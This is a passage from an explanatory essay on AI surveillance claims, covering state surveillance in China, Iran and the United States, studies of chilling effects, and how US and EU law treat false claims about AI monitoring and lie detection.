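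Recording could help clinicians a good deal. Reviewing videos improves newborn resuscitation and helps teams follow guidelines. Automatic records might also save clinicians paperwork, although speech recognition still makes errors that someone has to correct. But clinicians fear that people with plenty of time will later judge decisions they made in seconds. In one survey, about half of physicians opposed recording their encounters with patients, citing the risk of lawsuits.

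De Masi and colleagues worry that a recorded team might hide its emotions, favour actions that look good on record, or avoid an unusual treatment that the child needs. Studies of trauma teams have found that video review affects decisions and emotional expression, but those studies relied on interviews. Nobody seems to have measured whether children receive worse care as a result. An AI trained on such recordings would also learn how clinicians behave when they think someone is watching.

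People can behave very differently when they are observed. In a study of hand hygiene that De Masi and colleagues cite, clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when someone was observing them and 1.48 times an hour when nobody was. Hospitals want this effect for hand hygiene, but the same pressure could do harm in a resuscitation, where the right action is less obvious and a doctor may have to depart from the usual procedure. A separate meta-analysis found that people less often reported changing their behaviour for cameras than for human observers.

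De Masi and colleagues propose that clinicians should control the footage by default, and that managers and AI developers should need separate consent to use it. This should make it easier for a team to discuss its mistakes, but only if clinicians trust the arrangement. They may find a hospital's promise not to use a recording against them as hard to check as a manager's claim that an AI is listening.

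## Claims of AI surveillance by states

Escaping suspected AI surveillance is much harder when it means leaving a country rather than a job, and a government can imprison or deport people as well as dismiss them. By the compliance formula, penalties this large mean that a claim can change people's behavior even if they mostly doubt it.

### Why states advertise surveillance, and why they hide it

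Making people afraid of being caught costs a state less than policing them. Suppose a city wants a guard at each of its 500 busiest crossings for 16 hours a day. If each guard works 40 hours a week, the city needs 1,400 guards. It could instead put a camera at every crossing and hire only enough staff to check the pictures from 50. Pedestrians who don't know which 50 have to treat every crossing as a risk, much as inmates in a panopticon have to assume they could be watched at any moment. A jaywalker's actual chance of a fine is only a tenth of what it would be with full coverage, but that may be enough to deter jaywalking if the fine is high.

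Uncertainty about the rules makes people even more cautious. Everyone knows what jaywalking is, but someone who hears that an AI searches posts for disloyalty can't know which words it looks for, so she may avoid politics altogether. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear surveillance or punishment. A government that wants less criticism may welcome this effect, though one that only wants to prevent violence should consider it a harm.

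A government that would rather catch people than deter them has a reason to keep its surveillance capabilities secret. A journalist who does not know that the police can track her through her train bookings may lead them to her sources. Publicizing surveillance also allows courts and voters to object to it and encourages people to look for gaps in it. A government can partly achieve both deterrence and secrecy by boasting about its results while concealing its methods, but the public then cannot check its claims.

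### China in 2018

In 2017, police in the Chinese city of Xiangyang put up cameras linked to face recognition at a dangerous crossing, and a large screen showing jaywalkers' photographs, names and identity numbers. Mozur (2018) reports in *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams*, the New York Times article that Sadowski quoted, that people enjoyed seeing themselves on the screen until state media told them it was a punishment.

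The recognition was delayed and partly manual. Officials said that staff still sorted through the images to match them to people's identities. The screen often showed jaywalkers from weeks earlier, though the police had recently cut the delay to five or six days. Jaywalking still fell, but the screen may not have been the only cause, because at least one volunteer guard also worked at the crossing.

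Police at a railway station in Zhengzhou showed reporters glasses with built-in face recognition. The police said the glasses had helped them catch seven suspects and 26 people with fake identity papers (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). Mozur found that the glasses worked only if the target stood still for several seconds.

The station's deputy police chief told Mozur that officers took out the glasses while questioning a suspected heroin smuggler. They told the man that it didn't matter what he said, because the glasses could give them all the information they needed. He confessed, and turned out to have swallowed 60 small packs of heroin. Face recognition might have identified him, but it could not have detected the heroin in his stomach. His confession was true, but this is a single case that the police chose to publicise. It provides no evidence about innocent people, who often confessed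 in the experiments with invented keystroke logs and camera recordings.

The national system also had a problem of scale. A technology executive told Mozur that the government's watch list contained 20 to 30 million people, too many for the face recognition of the time. If software compared each passer-by with 25 million faces and wrongly matched two different people only once in a billion comparisons, it would still raise a false alarm for about one passer-by in 40. In a station with 100,000 passengers a day, that would be about 2,500 false alarms daily.

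ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020. It found officials buying surveillance equipment in the largest cities and the smallest villages, but judged coordination "partial at best" and the surveillance's effectiveness uncertain.

These findings of patchy technology elsewhere in China gave Uyghurs no good reason to feel safe. Reporters from Mozur's newspaper saw software in western China that tracked members of the Uyghur minority and mapped their relations with friends and family. Such software could be dangerous even when it was inaccurate. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) note in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that early versions of the policing platform in Xinjiang wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow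 it without question.

### China since then

The technology has improved greatly. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in 2026 that police glasses in Tianjin had quickly identified an elderly man who couldn't give his name or address, and that officers had reached his family within 20 minutes (republished in BCCCI, 2026). The report has the same promotional purpose as the stories from Zhengzhou, but there is much less reason now to doubt that the glasses can do this.

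Better evidence comes from a police system that its owners did not mean to make public. A security researcher who uses the pseudonym NetAskari found an unsecured web dashboard made for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing that hosted events in the 2022 Winter Olympics. It was a demonstration version but contained real people's data. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that it held passport photos, phone numbers and visa details for almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021, including NetAskari. It could record the carriage and seat in which someone arrived by train, and draw graphs of who met whom. According to NetAskari's own account, *Sharp Eyes*, the system also appears to collect photos from the face-recognition gates at ski resorts.

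According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026), the system had marked Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for The Telegraph, as "trackable" and recorded her 78 times at a single intersection. This is strong evidence that the police could combine cameras with travel records to follow a known person. A demonstration version does not show how often the system mistook one person for another, or how often officers acted on its results.

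Officials also still exaggerate what their surveillance can do. Ryan and colleagues quote a police division in Jiujiang that says its fleet of more than 560 drones provides "a comprehensive, all-encompassing, and all-time safety net" over 4,200 square kilometres. If each drone flew for two hours a day, an average of about 47 would be in the air at any moment, or one for every 90 square kilometres. The researchers also judge that city-wide surveillance networks are at a fairly early stage of using generative AI.

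Vendors now make bolder claims. At a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, firms advertised cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", as Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*. A camera may be able to measure a pulse, but inferring a motive from a pulse is much harder. Suspects who know that the police can recognise their faces may still find it easier to believe that the police can detect their motives too.

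### Iran's smart cameras

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Jina Amini died in the custody of the morality police, who enforce this rule, and protests spread across the country. Officials then promoted cameras as a way to enforce the law with less contact between police and women. A few weeks before her death, the head of the body that promotes Islamic morals had already said that cameras would compare images of women with the national identity database.

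On 8 April 2023, Iran's police said they would use "smart cameras" to identify unveiled women, then send them proof and a warning (*AFP's Iran police plan 'smart cameras' to nab unveiled women*, 2023). According to Amnesty International (2023), the police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, said the plan would start a week later and use face recognition to identify women on foot and report them to the judiciary.

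Just before that announcement, Kazemi and Mohajerin (2023), in *Surveillance and Secrecy*, compared such claims with the available evidence. They could not establish what kind of face recognition Iran had, how widely Iran used it, or where it came from, though a Chinese camera company reportedly had contracts with the police and the military. They found better evidence of older methods. Security forces posted pictures of unveiled women on pro-government social media channels and asked followers to identify them. Police had been texting people about improper dress in cars since at least 2019, and men with long hair reported receiving these messages.

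Matching a man's face to the identity database would have shown that he was a man, so the messages to men suggest that the system instead detected long hair through a windscreen and then looked up the number plate. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns 2019, but it fits what United Nations investigators later found.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes a mobile app called Nazer. The investigators obtained a copy of the app, which the police and approved members of the public use to report unveiled women in vehicles. The user enters the place, date, time and number plate. The app flags the vehicle to the police and texts the registered owner in real time, warning that the police may impound the car.

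The car's owner can't tell from the message whether the report came from a camera or a passer-by. If officials have spent months talking about smart cameras, she may well assume it was a camera. She may not have been in the car, since the app identifies a vehicle, not a face. The penalty is real either way, so the bluff is only about how the state found out.

Some women may also have faced real face recognition. In *Facial recognition and the morality police*, Belshaw quotes an activist who noticed that police arrested many women at home a day or two after an incident. Either face recognition or informants could explain this. The UN investigators found that the state had used drones to monitor women's dress in April 2024, and reported that a Tehran university had installed face recognition software at its gate that month.

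Many women mocked Radan's announcement and posted pictures of themselves with their hair uncovered, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Besides expressing anger, each picture showed other women that someone was openly breaking the rule, which should lower their estimate of the risk.

When the state can punish only a limited number of people, each person's risk also falls as more people break the rule. If the police can impound 1,000 cars a week and 10,000 women drive unveiled, each has a 10% risk of having her car impounded that week. If 100,000 do so, the risk is 1%, even if cameras identify all of them. Automatic fines would not be limited in this way, but impounding a car or holding a trial takes staff.

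Nobody seems to have measured how many women covered their hair because of the cameras. The government's later conduct suggests that fewer did than it wanted. Officials had promised that technology would make it unnecessary for police to confront unveiled women in the street, but in April 2024 the police launched a new plan that sent officers back out across the country to do so. A human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests under the plan that year.

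### Visa holders and observers in the United States

On 6 March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the State Department had launched a programme called "Catch and Revoke". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy* (2025) says that AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for terrorism, and that students could lose their visas.

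A lawsuit by associations of academics, *AAUP v. Rubio*, later produced evidence of how officials selected people. An immigration official testified that analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names and written reports on 100 to 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or to Jews. In these cases, people had compiled the list, which was far shorter than the one in the announcement. The testimony does not rule out that the State Department also used AI.

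In September 2025, the judge, William Young, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. He found that officials had singled out a few noncitizens for speaking in support of the Palestinians, rather than trying to deport all who held that view, and had intended the publicity to frighten the others into silence. Government lawyers had denied that any such policy existed. Noncitizen academics testified that they had avoided protests, cancelled travel or held back their writing.

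The arrests probably did more to silence people than the claim about AI. In the call-centre example, punishing one violation was enough to make staff believe again in a system they had started to doubt. A student who sees police arrest someone over an opinion article has a similar reason to believe that the government reads what students write, whoever found the article.

A second claim came from individual officers. In January 2026, a woman observing immigration agents in Portland, Maine, filmed one of them recording her details. When she asked why, he replied that they had a database and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), said it ran no database of domestic terrorists but did monitor and investigate threats to its officers and obstruction of their work.

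The agent may have been bluffing, but the denial doesn't prove it. The department denied having a particular kind of database, so it could still be keeping observers' faces or number plates under another name. 404 Media, a technology publication, reported that members of Congress had demanded that DHS define "domestic terrorist", and noted that the department had a vast array of surveillance tools. An observer therefore has no easy way to find out whether the agent's remark had any consequences for her.

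### When the technology is real

Calling such claims bluffs could endanger people, because much of the technology now exists and is widely used. Someone who read in 2018 that Chinese cameras were slow and badly connected, and acted on that in 2026, could expose herself and everyone she met.

A leaked May 2024 inventory from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) lists 115 systems and services in 11 categories, according to Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem*. Investigators can use a name, face, phone number or location to find immigration files, travel records, financial reports and vehicle movements. 404 Media's *Leaked Document Shows the Surveillance Tech at ICE’s Fingertips*, which first reported the document, also lists phone location data and tools for working undercover online.

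The government has since bought a great deal of surveillance technology. The Guardian's *Report sheds light on ICE’s booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools* describes a study of contracts that ICE and the border agency gave to 11 surveillance companies. The contracts' value doubled from 2024 to just over $310 million in 2025, then reached $513 million in 2026. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a tool called Tangles, which can try to identify faces in a picture, judge the sentiment of a post and put accounts on a watch list, all without a warrant. Schneier's *Smart Glasses for the Authorities* noted in May 2026 that ICE was developing glasses with face recognition linked to several databases.

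ICE can also use other agencies' equipment. Flock Safety makes cameras that read number plates and has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. The company says ICE has no direct access unless those agencies deliberately allow it. But The Journalist's Resource cites a 404 Media count of more than 4,000 searches of Flock's data that state and local officers ran for federal agencies. ICE can therefore get the information even if the company's statement is true.

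Agents have used some of these tools on protesters as well as immigrants, according to PBS. Local police have access to others. The Standing (2026), an online archive, cites NPR reporting from June 2026 that about 1,300 agencies had access to a face-scanning app from DHS. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said that the system was known to produce false matches and kept data for 15 years. If officers trust a false match, they can harm an innocent person.

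Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in July 2026 described how DHS was connecting such systems. Once the systems are connected, an observer's number plate, harmless in itself, can be used to find her address and relatives.

None of this shows that every official claim is true. An inventory listing or payment record for a tool doesn't show how well it works or how many officers use it. The same is true of the more than 300,000 Chinese procurement records in the study that Tatlow and Feng (2026) discuss in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. An agency that can identify any face its officers photograph may still be unable to watch everyone or read intentions.

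People also don't need to settle whether a claim is true before they decide what to do. Suppose that deportation would be 10,000 times as bad for a visa holder as leaving her phone at home during a protest. Leaving it is worthwhile if it lowers her risk of deportation by more than one in 10,000, so she should probably do it even if she doubts the claim. If giving up protest altogether would be 1,000 times as bad as leaving her phone at home, it would have to lower her risk by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. A doubtful claim can therefore justify a minor precaution without justifying giving up protest. A University of Michigan briefing (2026) on ICE surveillance advises people to keep their phone software up to date, use strong passwords and turn on multifactor authentication.

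### Measuring chilling effects

It is hard to count things people didn't say. The best-known attempt used the leaks of June 2013, in which Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Jonathon Penney, then a doctoral student, recalls in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that the leaks gave him a chance to study the effects of surveillance in real time.

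Using 32 months of data, Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013. Views fell by about 20%, and the trend, which had been rising, turned downwards. The data measure behaviour, and reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so the fall looks like a real chilling effect rather than the deterrence of crime.

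The study's data did not show who the readers were or why they stayed away. Interest in terrorism might have declined for other reasons, although articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same sudden fall in readership. Another study, based on Google search data, similarly found that after the leaks people became less likely to use search terms they believed might get them into trouble with the US government, according to The Intercept (2016). Both studies show how people respond to a credible revelation of real surveillance that the government had tried to keep secret. A government's boast about its own surveillance might have a smaller effect.

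Penney later asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to various threats. About 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online if they knew the government was monitoring them. They were stating their intentions for an imagined situation, and it is easier to say you would keep quiet than to notice every time you do. The figure can't be compared directly with the 20% fall in Wikipedia views because it counts people rather than visits.

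The Independent's *Government surveillance stops people sharing controversial opinions online, study suggests* describes an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed all of them a fictitious Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State group and asked whether they would comment on it or share it. The reminder made people who thought surveillance was justified less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute the difference to the reminder, but Stoycheff measured willingness to post rather than actual posts.

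Penney's two studies and Stoycheff's concern government monitoring in general. *Under AI Watch* (Ezzeddine and Bayerl, 2024) is one of the few studies of how people behave online under supposed AI surveillance.

In work publicised by Queen Mary University of London, Daragh Murray argues that AI systems that depend on large-scale data collection may lead people to change their daily activities, with consequences for democracy. His article presents this as a research question and a worry, and does not report a measured effect. The studies behind it rely mostly on interviews. Murray, Kimumwe and colleagues (2023) did qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and *I started seeing shadows everywhere* (Stevens and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects in Zimbabwe in more detail.

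Murray also worked on a United Nations study that drew on testimony from 152 activists and concluded that digital surveillance threatens democracy, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. In Britain, openDemocracy and St Andrews University interviewed 25 activists and surveyed more than 100. Such studies collect people's accounts of what they have done, which are better evidence than guesses about the future. But interviews with activists miss people whom fear has kept out of activism, and may overrepresent those most troubled by surveillance.

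Interviews show more than experiments do about how fear works. In ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*, a woman who had been in a Chinese re-education camp describes how she began to stay home all the time. A local police officer then had her teach his children English, and her father told her not to ask for payment. She had good reason to fear the cameras, because the state had already detained her once. An American who reads a reminder about monitoring in an online experiment has much less to fear, so the experiments may understate how surveillance affects people in the woman's position.

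### Backlash

Fear of surveillance can also lead people to protest. In August 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, demonstrators used an electric saw to cut down a "smart" lamppost that they thought could recognise faces. The government said the lampposts only collected data on things like traffic, weather and air quality. Here officials denied having a capability rather than claiming one, and the protesters didn't believe them, partly because they knew what mainland China claimed to be able to do.

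A state that advertises surveillance can therefore become unable to reassure people when its equipment is harmless. It may also provoke the people it most wants to control. In the workplace experiments, people who thought an AI was monitoring them criticised the monitoring more than those who thought a person was. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police, but that people will remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when official blunders cause them hardship.

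The Hong Kong protesters' worry about future surveillance was justified, although they were wrong about that lamppost. On 16 November 2026, the police switched on face recognition across a network of more than 10,000 cameras, some of them on smart lampposts, and they plan to have 60,000 cameras by 2028. In *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, a report in the state-run Global Times, Zhao (2026) gives the official assurances that only a few trained officers may use face recognition, that a supervisor must approve each use, and that the police will delete the facial data within 180 days. Residents can see the cameras but must rely on the government's account of how the police use them.

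## Which false capability claims the law reaches

A company that buys surveillance software may also have to rely on someone else's claims about what it does, but the company and the vendor's investors can complain to a regulator if the vendor lied. People monitored with the software are usually in a weaker position, because they bought nothing and the laws that protect them mostly restrict how machines may be used on them, rather than false claims made to them about what the machines can do.

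### Buyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. It can do this by proving either that the claim was false or that the company had no reasonable basis for it, because an advertiser who states a fact implies that it has evidence. A vendor that advertises 98% accuracy without testing its product can therefore break the law even if the figure turns out to be right.

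The FTC used both arguments against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint's explanation that the model was trained on scholarly abstracts and that Workado had never tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers submitted.

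An FTC official said the tool did no better than a coin toss. That is true if the tool correctly classified 53% of all texts in an even mix of human and AI writing. But Truth in Advertising describes the figure as the share of AI-written texts that the tool recognised (its sensitivity). A detector that recognised 53% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of human ones would be far better than a coin toss, though it would correctly classify only 76% of an even mix.

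The final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about its detector when it makes the claim, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the case (FTC). The order does not help a student whom a teacher wrongly accused because of the tool, since the student is not a customer.

Evolv sells AI-powered weapons scanners for entrances, and schools make up half of its business. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. A scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement doesn't define that rate, but it probably means that half of the people carrying nothing dangerous set off the alarm, because if it meant half of all alarms, the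 other half would have been real weapons.

The EFF, a digital rights group, quotes a statement in the complaint that the scanners detect only metal. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do. It gave the pupils nothing, and the publicity may have made the scanners less of a deterrent, since anyone could now read that they miss knives. But schools that believed the advertising could have relaxed other precautions, so they were probably better off knowing the scanners' limits.

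The FTC's main AI case of 2026 was against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms. The firms told small businesses that their "Active Listening" service used AI to listen to people's conversations through their smart devices and target advertisements at them. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists at a large markup. They agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

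The money goes to the businesses that bought the service. The FTC said the service would also have broken the law if it had worked as advertised, because clicking through an app's terms is not proper consent to eavesdropping in the home. A working system would have wronged the people it listened to, but this one was fictitious, so the only victims in the case were its buyers, even if some people who heard about it stopped talking freely near their phones.

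DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the case it discusses as the FTC's thirteenth on AI-washing since 2024. In seven of the last eight, companies had made the claims to other businesses. The law firm adds that if a company in such a case refuses to settle, the FTC can get compensation only slowly, by first winning an order against the company and then suing again for the money. Some companies can't pay anyway. CFO Dive reports that Air AI, which allegedly misled entrepreneurs about how much they would earn, accepted an $18 million judgment but will pay only $50,000.

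The FTC has also become more cautious about pursuing vendors whose products help others deceive. It set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI could write customer reviews, after deciding that its own complaint had not described a violation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It still pursues suppliers of misleading sales material, as it did the two smaller firms in the Cox case. A vendor that supplied the call-centre manager with a false notice for his wall would be doing something similar. But the notice deceives staff rather than customers, and none of these cases involved staff.

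### Investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats AI washing as ordinary fraud. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) summarises its case against the founder of Nate, a start-up with a shopping app. He raised over $42 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement. The SEC alleges that he knew contract workers entered many of the orders by hand.

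Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) reports that the founder, Albert Saniger, claimed a success rate of 93% to 97%, while prosecutors put the automation rate at "effectively zero". He allegedly restricted access to a dashboard that showed this rate and had workers prioritize investors' orders so the app would seem to work smoothly. Kempelen similarly controlled what his audience saw when he opened the cabinet of his chess machine. Saniger also faces criminal charges and has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, his was the first AI-washing case heading for trial instead of a settlement, so it may show how far courts will accept the SEC's approach.

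Investors have strong protection even without a trial. The former head of Kubient, which claimed to have AI that could detect fake views of advertisements, pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The SEC can also act when investors are misled through negligence. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), a start-up and its founder settled SEC charges that they had negligently misled more than 4,000 investors, though mostly about revenue and customers rather than what the AI could do.

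A more recent case involved no working product. On 1 October, Romero (2026) reported in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* that the SEC had sued over a cryptocurrency platform whose supposed AI trading signals never existed. Its operators allegedly impersonated advisers from well-known firms in WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. Whether the AI was exaggerated or imaginary therefore makes no legal difference for an investor, though it can matter a great deal to someone under surveillance.

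### Employees and lie detectors

The strongest American protection for people facing a machine is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. It forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test, and it lets those people sue. It has exceptions, including one for polygraph tests in some investigations of theft. The Act does not cover government employers, so it did not stop the Pentagon from testing the Joint Staff.

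Whether an AI tool counts as a lie detector depends mainly on its purpose. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* include polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used for "rendering a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". The definition does not require the device to work. Under federal regulations, a system that uses voice stress analysis counts even if it gives no opinion on honesty (eCFR). Software that judges applicants' honesty from their faces would probably count as a similar device.

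The law might not cover a program that judges only what people write. J. J. Keller's *801.2 Definitions* shows that the same regulations exclude written or oral "honesty" tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". The officials who wrote that exclusion had questionnaires in mind, but an employer could argue that it also applies to a language model used to look for lies in an applicant's answers.

Another of the Labor Department's regulations under the Act prohibits an employer from trying to make someone confess by pretending to use a polygraph, for example by leaving one in the interview room or suggesting that someone might use it. An employer who put a foil-covered box on the table and called it a polygraph would probably break this rule. But the rule is about polygraphs, so an employer who falsely claimed to have an AI lie detector could argue that it doesn't apply.

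### Video interviews in Massachusetts

Massachusetts law is broader. It covers devices and written examinations used for "purporting" to help detect deception, so an employer can't defend a test by showing that it doesn't work. Job applications must also carry a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) says claimants can in some cases recover at least $500 each, but that nobody tried to enforce the notice requirement for nearly 40 years.

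That changed in 2023, when Brendan Baker sued the pharmacy chain CVS, among others. He had applied for a supply chain job in January 2021 and recorded a video interview through a company called HireVue. According to HR Dive, he later learned that HireVue had analysed it with Affectiva's facial-tracking technology. He argued that this was an illegal lie detector test and that CVS had not given him the required notice. In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss the notice claim (New England Biz Law Update (2024)). Baker settled his individual claims that July, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024), so the court never decided whether the software was a lie detector.

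A similar suit against the bank JPMorgan failed. The applicant, Mozart Saint Cyr, alleged that HireVue's software had analysed his words, tone and face and could assess his integrity. Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* explains that the judge dismissed the lie detector claim because Saint Cyr had not plausibly alleged that anyone used the software to detect deception, and the possibility that it could do so was not enough.

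This test is hard for applicants to meet because they can seldom find out why an employer chose its software. It is easier when the employer boasts about what the software can do. A company that told applicants "our AI will know if you lie" would supply the evidence of purpose that Saint Cyr lacked, however badly the AI worked. If there were no AI, though, the company could reply that it had not tested anyone.

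### A microphone that listens for screams

People in the street have no equivalent of the polygraph statutes, and public pressure sometimes helps them more than a court does. Flock Safety, which makes number plate cameras, also sells microphones that listen for gunshots. In 2025 it advertised a feature called "Distress Detection", which would listen for people screaming. Guariglia (2026) writes that the EFF, where he works, warned the public about it that October. Flock changed "screaming" to "distress" in its advertisement and then, in July 2026, announced that it was removing the feature after "community consultation".

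The EFF, which had campaigned against the feature, claimed a victory. It had reason to credit itself for the decision, but Flock's explanation also suggests that objections mattered. Guariglia's main concerns were that the feature might send armed police to any loud argument and that it would break eavesdropping laws in several places. Those laws restrict real recording, so they would not apply to a city that only pretended to have the microphones. People also have to trust Flock's announcement, because the microphones are still there and a passer-by can't tell what their software is set to detect.

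### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how risky their uses are. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Two of the bans are relevant to claimed capabilities.

Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines give an example very close to the call centre. A firm may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, though this ban would not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so it would not cover software that looked for rude words in a transcript.

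The other ban, which began on the same day, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. An AI interviewer that falsely told migrants it could detect their lies, and frightened them into abandoning valid asylum claims, might meet all these conditions.

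The Act lists AI lie detectors ("polygraphs or similar tools") as high-risk when used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, but does not ban them outright. A system like iBorderCtrl's animated guard would be on the list, so its provider would have to manage risks, test the system, state its accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the resulting 2026 amendment moved the date for uses on this list to 2 December 2027 but left the Act's bans in force.

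A pure bluff almost certainly falls outside the Act. Both bans and the high-risk list apply to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A notice falsely claiming that AI is in use is not such a system. A call-centre manager in Paris would therefore break the Act by using AI to detect anger in his agents' voices, but not by falsely claiming to do so. Other laws might still apply. For example, the call centre records its calls, so data protection law may require the manager to be truthful about what he does with the recordings.

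An exaggeration is different because the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's advertising. If a vendor sold police a crude AI program as a lie detector, that description could make the program high-risk under the Act, even if the program could barely detect lies.

The table compares how the three laws would probably treat a private employer that uses, or claims to use, each method to judge job applicants' honesty. Courts have decided few of these questions.

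| Method | US polygraph act | Massachusetts law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice stress software | Prohibited | Prohibited | Probably banned, if it infers emotion |
| AI analysis of faces | Probably prohibited | Prohibited, if the purpose is to detect lies | Probably banned, if it infers emotion |
| AI analysis of written answers only | Probably allowed | Probably prohibited | High-risk, not banned |
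| False claim to have an AI lie detector | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |

### Possible remedies

Lawmakers could extend the rule that already protects buyers to people who are being monitored. Anyone who told people that a machine could detect or identify them would need evidence for the claim before making it. The call-centre manager with no system would have no evidence, so he would break the law as soon as he put up his notice. A manager with a real system could keep his test results on file, as Workado must, without telling staff which calls the system misses.

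It is harder to say how much evidence is enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards for reliable evidence about AI performance are still developing. A test on callers from one region may not apply to callers from another. Bluffers could also switch to vaguer warnings, such as "we use advanced technology to protect our customers". The tax letters in Uruguay suggest that these might work just as well. The rule would have to cover what a reasonable employee would think the notice meant, as the FTC's rule does for customers. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the rule applied to American police, whom courts usually allow to lie to suspects.

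The argument for independent testing is that a vendor that collects its own evidence can choose an easy test. Independent testing proved useful in the jail study of voice stress software, where urine samples revealed failures not mentioned in the advertising. The EU's high-risk rules generally let providers assess polygraph-type tools themselves. Vendors can object that independent testing is expensive, that an update may make the results out of date, and that publishing weaknesses would help people evade the system. They could meet the last objection by giving the details only to a regulator.

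More seriously, certification could make a detector more coercive. When liars are rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly innocent people, and an innocent suspect who hears that the government approved it might find it even harder to insist that it is wrong. A certificate would have to state how often the detector's flags are wrong in the setting where people will use it.

If people who are being watched had a right to sue, they would depend less on regulators. Fixed minimum damages, as in Massachusetts, would help because the harm is hard to prove. An agent who was needlessly anxious for a year has no lost wages to show a court. But such damages can be out of proportion. An employer that left the required notice off 20,000 applications could owe $500 for each, or $10 million in total, even if it had never tested anyone for lying.

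A right to sue also helps only people who suspect they have a case. An agent who believes the notice has no reason to consult a lawyer, and one who doubts it can't easily find out whether she is right. The right would help her more if she could first demand the manager's evidence, or ask a regulator to inspect it, so that she didn't have to test the claim by being rude to a caller.

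## Telling people what an AI system does and how well it works

A call-centre agent with a right to see her manager's evidence about an AI system would still have to ask for it. Lawmakers could instead require the manager to state what the system does and how well it works in the notice that tells staff about it. Many laws already require organisations to disclose their use of AI, mostly to protect the people it assesses, but disclosure also changes how those people behave. For example, job applicants describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. If a sign says only "AI monitors this exam", students have to guess what the software can detect and what will happen if it detects something. The sign can therefore work as a threat even if it is true and nobody meant it as one.

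### Three notices for one weak detector

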